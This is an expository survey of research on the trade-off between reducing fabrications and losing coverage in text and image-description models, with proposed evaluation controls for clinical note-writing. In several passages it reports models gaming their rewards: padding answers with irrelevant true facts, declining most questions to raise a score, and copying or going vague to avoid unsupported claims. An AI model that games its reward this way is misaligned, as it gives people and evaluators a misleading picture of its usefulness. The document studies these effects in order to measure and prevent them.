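Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several settings. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

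| $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second row of results, with $\lambda$ at 0.01 and no relevance term, has the best precision and many supported claims, but the worst answers according to GPT-4o. The model had learned to add true statements with little bearing on the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

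Chen and colleagues' main model has $\lambda = 0$, so its reward has no separate term for detail, but its answers had 23% more supported claims than the original model's. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, and this SFT step cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised the number to 29.0. The extra 1 in the reward's first term may have helped, but it matters little in answers this long, so it is unclear why detail rose so much.

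In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce KLCF, a method that replaces the count of supported claims with a checklist. They build the checklist by sampling eight answers to each question from the original model, extracting the claims and keeping the important ones that Wikipedia supports. The checklist therefore contains only facts that the model can already produce, so rewarding coverage doesn't encourage the model to guess about things it never learned.

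During training, a judge labels each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Three scores follow:

- recall is the share of all items that are consistent;
- checklist precision is the share of consistent items among those that are either consistent or contradicted;
- truthfulness is the average score that a separate model gives to all the answer's claims, on the checklist or not.

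The third score is needed because the first two ignore claims about anything outside the checklist. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and length. Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three main scores when training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the table, recall is $R_K$, which compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target $K$. The target is 32 for the LongWiki questions and 64 for the LongFact questions.

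| Weights: recall / checklist precision / truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

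On LongWiki, rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision from 0.44 to 0.72 but cut recall from 0.66 to 0.37. When recall received a quarter of the reward's weight, precision rose only to 0.55, but recall did not fall. The trained models form a trade-off curve between precision and recall, and the original model lies inside that curve because one setting improved both measures. This is the section's clearest evidence that a developer can choose a point on the curve by changing the reward, although recall here also counts irrelevant claims.

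A checklist may not be essential. Li and colleagues also trained an SFT model with a reward for precision plus the number of claims. Its LongWiki recall rose from 0.50 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.53 to 0.57. KLCF reached 0.66 recall and 0.60 precision from the same starting point, so the simpler reward produced much of the improvement.

### Deleting as little as possible

Supervised fine-tuning can preserve content without a reward. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on shortened answers and told it how accurate each answer was supposed to be. The model can then learn to leave out more only when the user asks for greater accuracy.

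For each person, the model first wrote a short, unrestricted biography from memory. GPT-4 split it into facts, and the model estimated the probability that each fact was true. A program then deleted facts, least confident first, until the share of remaining facts that Wikipedia supported reached a target between 10% and 100%. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where possible. With up to ten targets per person, this process produced 3,302 training examples from 450 people.

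This removes the fewest facts only if the model is less confident in every false fact than in any true one. Suppose a biography has ten facts, and the three false ones rank first, third and sixth when the facts are sorted from least to most confident. To make at least 80% of the remaining facts true, the program deletes the first three, including one true fact, and keeps seven. Deleting one false fact would leave 78% true, which is too low, but deleting two would keep eight facts with 88% true. To reach 100%, the program deletes six facts and keeps four, although seven are true. A developer with a transcript could avoid this loss by deleting whatever a good support checker rejects.

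Gong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on these examples and tested it on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how often its biographies reached the target.

| Model | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

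Putting the target in the prompt had no useful effect before training. After training, the model responded to the target but still missed it in most biographies. It met a 100% target more often than a 90% target, probably because it wrote far fewer facts at 100%, and a very short biography is easier to get entirely right.

Gong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of facts in each biography. The trained model's curve lies slightly outside the original model's at most points, and its advantage is clearest at high accuracy. The count includes false facts, but this doesn't bias comparisons at equal accuracy, where a biography with more facts also has more true ones. The small gap between the curves suggests that the model mainly learned when to leave things out and, to a lesser extent, how to tell true facts from false ones.

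### An independent reproduction of five methods

Amatya and colleagues tested whether results like these hold up. They reproduced Chen and colleagues' method and four others that also train models to answer from memory:

- FLAME uses SFT on the model's own answers to factual questions, followed by DPO on pairs ranked by precision.
- FactAlign labels answers as good or bad according to an F1 score and also labels single sentences.
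- KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives a smaller reward for declining to answer.
- FAITH puts an estimate of what the model knows into the prompt and rewards answers that fit it.

They first followed each paper's own procedure as closely as they could, but no method reproduced in full. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each of the five methods and compared the results on the same four sets of questions. The table shows the results for biographies, excluding claims irrelevant to the request. F1@20 treats 20 supported claims as full recall.

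| Training | Supported, relevant claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

This table includes the only two results on the common benchmark that were significantly better than the original model's. One is FAITH's gain in precision, which came from biographies about three words long. The other is a gain of 0.017 in F1@20 for Chen and colleagues' reward, which stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the target from 20 claims to 23. With all five methods, the trained model produced fewer supported and relevant claims than the original model.

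This is more a reason for caution about published gains than a judgment on the methods, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the common benchmark, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and often for less time than the original papers. The lack of a source also limits what any reward for coverage could do, since a model that doesn't know more facts about a person can only guess, while a model with a transcript can find more by reading it.

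Training time matters most for Chen and colleagues' reward. The rerun used 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The rerun's first version lacked the relevance term. Its precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A second version with the full reward gave similar results. Chen and colleagues reported that precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8.

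The loss of detail seems to come from the SFT step. On the common benchmark, the model's biographies had 12.0 supported claims before SFT, 10.3 after it and 10.1 after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop after SFT, but then a recovery during reinforcement learning. The rerun may have stopped too early for that recovery to occur.

The rerun also showed that the reward can favour irrelevant text. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model from the first version replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term. But training may not have made such padding more common, because biographies with irrelevant but supported claims were at least as common after the other methods that gave long answers.

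Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality, but it was smaller than in the original paper. With Llama 2 at 70 billion parameters, the share of supported facts in biographies was 54.2% after FLAME and 51.6% after ordinary SFT and DPO, a gap of 2.6 points compared with 5.6 in the paper. Ordinary SFT without DPO reached 53.9%, so FLAME's advantage came mostly from avoiding the drop in factuality that ordinary DPO caused. They did not reproduce the paper's finding that FLAME improves factuality without reducing helpfulness. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the paper. They had to substitute their own reward models for FLAME's unreleased ones, which may explain part of the difference.

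KnowRL's published improvement also reproduced, but because the model declined more questions. Its score on a set of short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. The score excludes declined questions, and their share rose from 10% to 93%. The reward makes frequent declining likely. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

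FactAlign, whose training signal includes recall, gave the most encouraging result. The released model made 32.4 supported claims and 12.0 unsupported ones per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for the model it was trained from. But when Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model without the general-purpose data in the original mixture, its F1 score fell from 0.428 to 0.401. The FactAlign paper also found a slight loss without those data, so the improvement apparently depends on the mixture as well as on the reward for coverage.

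## Evidence from image descriptions

A description of a photograph is easier to check than a description of a consultation, because people can list the objects in the photograph and a program can compare any description with that list. The program counts objects that appear only in the description as fabrications and objects that appear only on the list as omissions. The same list is enough to count both, and no language model has to judge the result.

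Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built such a test from 1,004 photographs. Annotators listed every visible object in each, including background such as carpet and floor. The model being tested receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its description and keeps those that name one of the 337 kinds of object in the annotations, which removes words like "distance" and "side". If $M$ is the set of objects mentioned and $A$ the set of annotated objects, then

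$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|A|}$$

For objects, CHAIR is one minus the support rate, and Cover is the coverage. A third measure, Hal, is 1 if the description contains any invented object and 0 otherwise. AMBER reports the average of each measure over all images.

### One photograph, four descriptions

Suppose the annotators list eight objects in a photograph: a woman, a dog, a leash, a bench, a tree, grass, a path and the sky.

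| Objects mentioned | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, dog, bench, grass, car | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| woman, dog, bench, grass | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| woman, dog | 0% | 0 | 25% |
| woman, dog, bench, grass, leash | 0% | 0 | 62.5% |

A model could improve on the description with the car by dropping only the car, by dropping the car along with the bench and the grass, or by replacing the car with the leash. CHAIR and Hal are the same for all three changes, and only Cover differs.

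Hal also penalises long descriptions. If each mention has an independent 5% chance of being invented, a description with five objects has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 40% chance. Among the nine models Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4V had the best CHAIR (4.6%) and the best Cover (67.1%). Yet its Hal was 30.7%, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, which covered only 49.4% of the objects. When they cut descriptions off at different points, both Hal and Cover rose with length. Invented objects mostly appeared in the middle and later parts, so a model can lower its error rate just by stopping early.

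The program makes some mistakes, such as treating "water bottle" as a mention of water. It also checks only whether objects exist, so it does not penalize a description that calls a brown dog white.

### Training on preference pairs

In *Beyond Seeing* (November 2026), Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad trained four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on published preference pairs. The better text in each pair is meant to correct the errors in the worse one. They trained two versions on the pairs as published and two on pairs that other models had first checked and, where necessary, repaired. CHAIR fell from 7.7% to between 5.2% and 5.6%, and Cover fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%.

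Alqahtani and colleagues say that these averages are consistent with a trade-off but don't establish a cause. Establishing one would require comparing the descriptions image by image to see which of the objects that disappeared were invented and which were real. They also ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the small fall in Cover. In a separate test with yes/no questions, however, the three trained versions with valid results also missed slightly more of the objects that were present, with recall falling from 79.1% to about 78%.

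The averages do give a rough exchange rate. For every 100 annotated objects, the number of invented ones is about

$$100 \times \text{Cover} \times \frac{\text{CHAIR}}{1-\text{CHAIR}}$$

This is only an estimate, because AMBER averages ratios over images. By this formula, the original model names 51.7 real objects and 4.3 invented ones, and the version trained with standard DPO names 49.9 and 2.7. Training therefore removed about 1.1 real objects for each invented one. Dropping mentions at random would have removed about twelve, since the original model names real and invented objects in that ratio. The omissions were therefore not random, but the trained model may still have learned to leave out more doubtful objects without recognizing objects any more accurately.

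Other groups trained the same LLaVA model on pairs they made in different ways.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, wanted on-policy pairs, meaning pairs of texts that the model would be likely to write. They argue that DPO can hardly teach a model to write a text to which it assigns very low probability, because a single step can multiply that probability enough to satisfy the loss while the model still almost never writes the text. They had GPT-4V make minimal corrections to the model's descriptions, then fine-tuned the model on the corrected texts and on reference texts before starting DPO.

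In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) have the model correct its own description. Object detectors and larger vision models check the description, and the model removes or replaces whatever fails the checks. It then adds missing visual details, and the checks run again. The corrected description becomes the better text.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sampled two answers from the model and preferred the one with the lower CHAIR score, which they calculated using a detector's list of objects.

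*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs of images from public datasets, some with human corrections. The images in each pair differ in a small but important detail, and each image has its own text. The full method trains the model both to prefer the right text and to match each text to its image.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, synthesised images from a vision-language model's own captions. A judge model noted which objects recurred across the original and synthetic images, and the vision-language model wrote eight descriptions using those notes. The judge then picked the best-grounded and worst-grounded descriptions.

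The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each group measured its own starting point, so the figures before training differ slightly. The last column uses the estimate above.

| Training | CHAIR, before → after | Cover, before → after | Real objects lost per invented one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani and colleagues, standard DPO | 7.7% → 5.2% | 51.7% → 49.9% | 1.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, on-policy pairs | 7.7% → 2.2% | 51.6% → 47.9% | 1.1 |
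| Compagnoni and colleagues, β = 0.2 | 7.6% → 3.0% | 51.7% → 46.6% | 1.8 |
| Lim and colleagues, self-corrected pairs | 7.1% → 3.3% | 50.5% → 40.8% | 3.9 |
| Li and colleagues, full method | 8.8% → 3.3% | 50.1% → 53.6% | none |
| Li and colleagues, plain DPO on their pairs | 8.8% → 4.9% | 50.1% → 58.2% | none |
| Nam and Jeong, synthesised pairs | 7.9% → 1.8% | not reported | unknown |

### Why some models kept their coverage

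The criterion that Compagnoni and colleagues used does not count omissions, so an answer that mentions fewer objects can win just because it has fewer chances to include an invented one. They also lowered β, which lets DPO move the model further from its starting point. As β went from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2, CHAIR fell from 3.8% to 3.2% to 3.0%, and Cover fell from 48.7% to 47.4% to 46.6%. By the same estimate, the model lost nearly four real objects per invented one removed when β went from 0.5 to 0.3, and about six when it went from 0.3 to 0.2. More correct content is lost per invention removed as the model gets more cautious, as in the worked example with a cut-off for doubtful claims.

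The result from Lim and colleagues is more surprising, because their procedure explicitly restores missing detail. Cover still fell by almost ten points, and by eleven in a larger, 13-billion-parameter model. The final filter may be one reason. It discards any example whose description keeps failing the checks, and a description that mentions many small or unusual objects has more chances to fail. The remaining pairs may therefore favour descriptions with fewer such objects, but the study doesn't test this.

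In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the loss of coverage came from DPO. Fine-tuning alone, on the corrected and reference texts, lowered CHAIR to 5.6% and raised Cover to 52.8%, improving both. DPO then cut CHAIR to 2.2% but also lowered Cover to 47.9%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models are slightly conservative and may omit ambiguous details. The fine-tuning still helped, because DPO without it reached nearly the same Cover (48.0%) but a higher CHAIR (3.8%).

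Li and colleagues report the clearest case of a shifted curve, since CHAIR fell by more than half while Cover rose. The pairs probably account for much of the improvement, because plain DPO on the same data raised Cover even more. Texts for two images that differ in one detail should contain about the same number of claims, so these pairs, like the replacement pairs discussed earlier, give little reward for brevity. The step from plain DPO to the full method looks more like a trade-off, since it lowered CHAIR by another 1.6 points but also lowered Cover by 4.6.

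Nam and Jeong report the lowest CHAIR in the table, but they give only AMBER's hallucination measures and leave out Cover, which can be computed from the same descriptions and annotations. Their model's accuracy on MMStar, a multiple-choice test of visual questions, rose slightly after training, from 33.4% to 35.4%, which suggests that the model hasn't merely become cautious. But a model can get better at answering questions about an object and still leave that object out of a description.

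### Methods that leave the model untrained

Developers can also reduce hallucination during generation, for example by changing how the model chooses its next word or how much attention it gives to the image. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, September 2026) reassesses six such methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. It uses the term "risk suppression" for lowering the error count by making fewer visual claims.

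On AMBER, the hallucination score (Hal) and the coverage of real objects (Cover) had a correlation of 0.70, so descriptions with fewer hallucinations also tended to mention fewer real objects. The correlation was 0.73 on a second captioning test. AFTER, the method with the lowest Hal, also reduced Cover. No method both reduced hallucinations and mentioned more real objects than the original model. On MMStar, where a vague description doesn't help, only two of the 18 combinations of model and method improved fine-grained perception by more than one point.

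Caution explains only part of the correlations. The methods VCD and M3ID made descriptions longer, which added both real and invented objects, while CAAC and CEI lowered hallucination on the captioning test without losing recall. Fazli and Zhu, who co-wrote the reassessment, had helped develop CAAC and CEI, so an outside replication would be useful.

Fazli and colleagues did not test training, so their results can't show that preference training suppresses claims. The models from Li and colleagues invented less and mentioned more real objects, a combination that none of the six methods achieved.

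### How a combined score hides a loss

Li and colleagues also combine the two measures in an F1 score, with 1 − CHAIR as precision and Cover as recall. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, a newer model, the first of their three training stages lowered CHAIR from 8.7% to 4.4% and Cover from 61.1% to 59.3%. F1 stayed at 73.2%, so F1 alone would not show either change. After the last stage, F1 had risen to 73.8%, but Cover was 60.2%, still below its initial 61.1%.

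This happens because F1 weights omissions relative to fabrications. A small change in Cover moves the score as much as a change in CHAIR that is $\left(\frac{1-\text{CHAIR}}{\text{Cover}}\right)^2$ times as large. At this model's starting point the factor is about 2.2, so F1 stays about the same if Cover falls by one point and CHAIR falls by 2.2 points. The factor depends on the formula and the model's current scores, regardless of what the reader needs.

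F1 does reveal large losses. For the model from Lim and colleagues, the calculated F1 falls from 65.4% before training to 57.4% after. Plain DPO has a higher F1 than the full method of Li and colleagues, at 72.2% against 69.0%, although they present the full method as better because it hallucinates less.

AMBER's overall score can't show a loss of coverage in descriptions, because it averages 1 − CHAIR with an F1 score from yes/no questions and leaves out Cover. CHAIR alone can be just as misleading. In a comparison compiled by Compagnoni and colleagues, two trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, called MFPO and REVERSE, have nearly the same CHAIR (4.1% and 4.0%), but MFPO covers 55.7% of the objects and REVERSE covers 26.9%.

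### From objects to clinical facts

Objects in an image are easy to list because annotators can point to them, and Wang and colleagues discarded the images that were too hard to annotate. Difficult medical consultations have to be kept, and in those a fact may depend on several remarks, or on one that the patient later corrects.

A clinical fact also includes more than whether something is present. A drug's dose and whether the patient still takes it matter as much as its name. Negation is another problem, because a program that only extracts nouns would count "no cars in sight" as a mention of a car and "no chest pain" as chest pain.

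AMBER weights every object equally. This is tolerable for photographs, where it rarely matters whether a description omits the sky or the grass. In a medical consultation, a two-point fall in coverage could mean omitting small talk or omitting penicillin allergies, so some clinical measures weight facts by importance. An image description also doesn't need to mention everything in view, such as the floor, so a Cover of 50% may be good, but a clinical note with only half of its required facts is poor.

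The results above for Cover after preference training also call for caution because they all come from the LLaVA family, mostly from a version released in 2023. Newer models start with fewer inventions to remove. When Nam and Jeong applied their method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR fell only from 5.0% to 4.1%, and they did not report Cover for that model either.

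## How to design a comparison that shows the trade-off

Many gaps in the earlier experiments, such as the missing coverage figures in Nam and Jeong, would have taken little work to fill, but the developer has to plan for them, ideally before training starts.

### Pairing the notes and separating the counts

The original and trained models should write notes for the same consultations. Otherwise, the effect of a difference between the consultations can be mistaken for an effect of training. In the census by Fox and colleagues, such differences changed the error rate a great deal.

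Pairing also lets the developer track individual facts. Suppose a consultation has 20 relevant facts and each model's note states 15 of them. Coverage is 75% for both, but the trained model may have lost five facts, including an allergy, and gained five others. Losses and gains are therefore worth counting as well as the net change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* when they delete doubtful claims from answers. They take only the answers that contained enough correct information before the deletion and measure how many still do afterwards, so that information the model never supplied isn't counted as a loss from the deletion.

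Fabrications and omissions need separate counts because two very different models can get similar combined scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about images. People wrote a list of facts for each question and marked the essential ones. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing.

| Model | Accurate | Covers the essential facts | No contradiction |
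|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 59.9% | 64.7% |

The gap in accuracy is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The other two columns show that Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves out less than GPT-5 but gets more wrong.

Each fabrication and omission also needs a severity grade. Suppose training removes 40 fabrications from a set of notes and adds 30 omissions. Total errors fall by ten, but if four of the removed fabrications and nine of the new omissions are critical, critical errors rise by five. Reviewers can grade both kinds of error by asking whether the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of the error. If the developer wants to turn the grades into a weighted score, they have to fix the weights before anyone reads the notes, because afterwards they could usually find weights that favour the trained model.

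### Refusals, length and copying

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by how often their summaries of articles contain unsupported statements. It calculates this rate only from the articles a model summarised, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

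The answer rate can matter more than the hallucination rate. In Vectara's August 2025 table, the hallucination rate was 1.1% for Kimi K2 Instruct and 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Kimi answered only 89.5% of the time, while Gemini always answered. Kimi therefore produced a supported summary for about 88.5% of the articles, compared with 99.3% for Gemini.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Cheng and colleagues tested models on factual questions without giving them a source. o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined or hedged on 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was ahead by 64.3% to 58.2%. The choice is easier for clinical notes because the doctor needs one for every patient, so a refusal or an empty section should count in the average as zero coverage of the facts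 that belong there.

Vectara's rules leave other gaps. The prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length but sets no minimum, so a model may write a single safe sentence, and readers could detect this only from the length column. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), the documentation for the first version, acknowledges that a summariser that only copied from the article would have a hallucination rate of zero. A developer should also report the share of copied words, because models learned to copy, refuse or write empty sentences as shortcuts when the reward measured only support.

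A benchmark can also penalise evasion directly. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores long answers based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models check whether the document supports everything in the answer and whether the answer addresses the request. If all three decide that it doesn't address the request, the answer counts as inaccurate, however well supported it is. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer says only that the company "faced challenges". This rule lowered the models' scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

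The rule probably catches only obvious cases. Based on the published error rates, each judge alone seems to have missed between 63% and 81% of the evasive answers in a test set. Because all three have to agree, the rule would then catch at most 19% of them. The current version of the benchmark has two newer judges and still counts evasive answers as inaccurate. This kind of rule can't replace a measure of coverage, because a judge that assesses each answer as a whole would accept a note that deals properly with the consultation but leaves out one allergy.

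### Comparing at equal length

A shorter text can get a better score even if its main content is the same. In an experiment from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a model cut answers down to their core only by deleting words, and auditors compared the core content before and after. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. A judge model wrongly flagged 73 of 138 original answers as hallucinated, but flagged only 32 of the shortened ones. A developer who trained a model to leave out elaboration could get the same improvement from this judge without making any answer more accurate.

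Setting the same maximum length for both models does not make their outputs equally long. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that reduced invented objects in image captions. It also shortened the captions from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Under a shared limit of 64 tokens, captions still averaged 28 words with the method and 50 without it. The paper lists a fully length-matched evaluation, with people judging quality, as its most important missing control.

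*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) comes closer to showing the trade-off. Its method reduced hallucinations by 35–74%, while length stayed within 0.5% of the original and the number of claims changed by between −9.7% and +4.2%. Fewer claims can't explain a reduction that large. But the number of claims doesn't show whether they were relevant, so a note-writing study would still need a list of relevant facts.

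Another option is to match coverage and compare fabrications, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for image descriptions. This suits clinical notes well, because a doctor cares much more about how many fabrications come with a given amount of useful content than about the word count.

A single matched point can still mislead if the two trade-off curves cross. To draw the curves, the developer applies a series of cut-offs to each model's claims and plots coverage against the support rate at each cut-off. Cut-offs only delete claims and can't restore facts the model left out, so they trace only the lower-coverage part of the curve. To extend it, both models should also write notes from prompts that ask for more detail. If no prompt brings the trained model up to the original model's coverage, the original model is the only option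 at high coverage.

### The matched-deletion control

The trained model may simply have learned to leave out the claims that the original model was least certain of. No training is necessary for that, because a program can delete them. The matched-deletion control compares the trained model with such a program:

1. Split the original model's note into claims.
2. Estimate how certain the original model is of each claim, for example by having it write ten notes for the same transcript and counting how many contain the claim.
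3. Delete the least certain claims until the note has as many claims as the trained model's note for that consultation.
4. Score the shortened note and the trained model's note in the same way.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) defines this kind of deletion formally as

$$F_t(x, L(x)) = \{c \in L(x) : s(c) \le t\}$$

where $L(x)$ is the set of claims in the answer to $x$, $s(c)$ is the uncertainty of claim $c$, and $t$ is the cut-off. Rehman and Yeh calibrated one cut-off for a whole set of answers, but the control sets $t$ separately for each note, at whatever value gives the right number of claims.

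Models A and B from the first worked example show how to read the result. Their base model wrote 18 claims, three of them fabrications. Suppose the claims are ranked from least to most certain, and the fabrications come first, fourth and tenth.

| Note | Claims | Supported | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Base, seven least certain claims deleted | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Base, seven claims deleted at random (average) | 11 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
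| Model B | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Base, two least certain claims deleted | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Base, two claims deleted at random (average) | 16 | 13.3 | 2.7 |

Model A does no better than deleting the claims the base model is least certain of, so training only moved it along the curve, while Model B does better, so training shifted the curve. Random deletion is too weak a control because Model A beats it, which makes it look as if training taught the model to separate doubtful claims from safe ones, when the base model's certainty already separated them.

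Published results sometimes allow only the weaker comparison, with random deletion. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that training cut the number of claims in a model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Deleting claims at random until 13.6 remained would have left about 4.0 correct ones, so the training was far more selective. To show how much of this selectivity the original model already had, one would have to delete the claims it was least certain of first.

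The measure of certainty should come from the original model. Ranking the claims with a strong support checker instead would add information that the model lacked, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of saying less. The checker is still useful as a second control. If deleting the claims it rejects works as well as the trained model, the developer could have skipped the training and run the checker on every note.

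A model can also say less by making its claims less specific. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites evidence that this can work better than deleting them. A model that learned to write "takes a painkiller" instead of "takes ibuprofen 400 mg" might produce more supported claims than the deletion control without getting any better at extracting facts from the transcript. The list of facts therefore has to include the drug and the dose as separate items.

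The closest published test cuts off the end of the text instead of deleting doubtful claims. In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) study ways of shortening a chatbot's answers without retraining it, and compare each with cutting off the original answer at the same length. One of their own methods removed 20–34% of the text on held-out test questions and passed their preregistered quality tests, but they then proved that it could only make answers stop earlier. In a sample of answers they examined closely, all 56 sentences it removed contained new information, and it removed none of the 12 redundant ones. None of the 23 other families of techniques they tried selected content better than cutting off the end.

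For clinical notes, cutting off the end would be too weak a baseline. The plan usually comes last, so the shortened note would lose the treatment and the follow-up appointment.

### Held-out checkers and blinded reviewers

A checker used in training can't evaluate the result fairly, and neither can a checker from the same family as the trained model. Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. The held-out checker should therefore come from a different family than both the trained model and the checker used in training.

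Even an independent checker can miss most of the harm. Alyosify and colleagues also built ELIDE, which hides a sentence from the reader if a language model judges that earlier sentences already imply it, and scored it with a different model. On 670 prompts, ELIDE kept more of the content than cutting off the end did, and it looked sound on every automatic measure. They then read 936 of the deletions and judged 59% of them harmful. Another judge model accepted about nine in ten of those harmful deletions. In a list of names, for example, ELIDE kept "It is a unisex name" for the first name it applied to and deleted it for later ones, so readers could no longer tell which of the others were unisex. The same could happen to "no tenderness" in a note about both knees.

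A much stricter threshold made ELIDE delete far less, but about 60% of those deletions were harmful. Restricting which earlier sentences it could compare with lowered the harmful share to 10.2% on new prompts. The research team read the deletions itself, and the answers were ordinary chatbot replies, so the percentages won't carry over to clinical notes. The experiment is still a good reason to have clinicians read a sample of the content that disappeared after training.

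The clinicians need one fixed set of instructions, because Fox and colleagues found that changing the instructions alone more than tripled the share of notes with an error. They also shouldn't know which model wrote a note. A program should put all notes into the same format, because a habit such as always using bullet points can identify a model even after the labels are removed. The set should also include some duplicate notes, to measure how consistent each clinician is, and some false claims of error, to test whether the clinician accepts whatever someone else has flagged.

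### Planting facts in the source

A developer can avoid many arguments about what a note should contain by putting known facts into the consultation. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, survey work on invented clinical conversations, in which a scenario fixes the facts and a language model turns them into speech. The same approach can produce test cases for both kinds of error:

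| In the conversation | In a correct note | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The patient once had a rash from penicillin | The reaction to penicillin | Omission |
| "Two tablets, actually one" | One tablet | Contradiction |
| Nobody mentions allergies | No statement about allergies | Fabrication |

The reviewer then answers a narrow question about each note, which leaves much less room for judgement than a general search for errors. The test is stricter if the model also writes a second note from the same conversation with the planted fact removed. If the penicillin rash appears in that note too, the model didn't get it from the conversation.

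Someone has to check each conversation first. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that models playing the patient and the doctor can drift from the scenario or contradict it. The patient may also mention the planted fact several times, which makes it harder to miss than in a real consultation.

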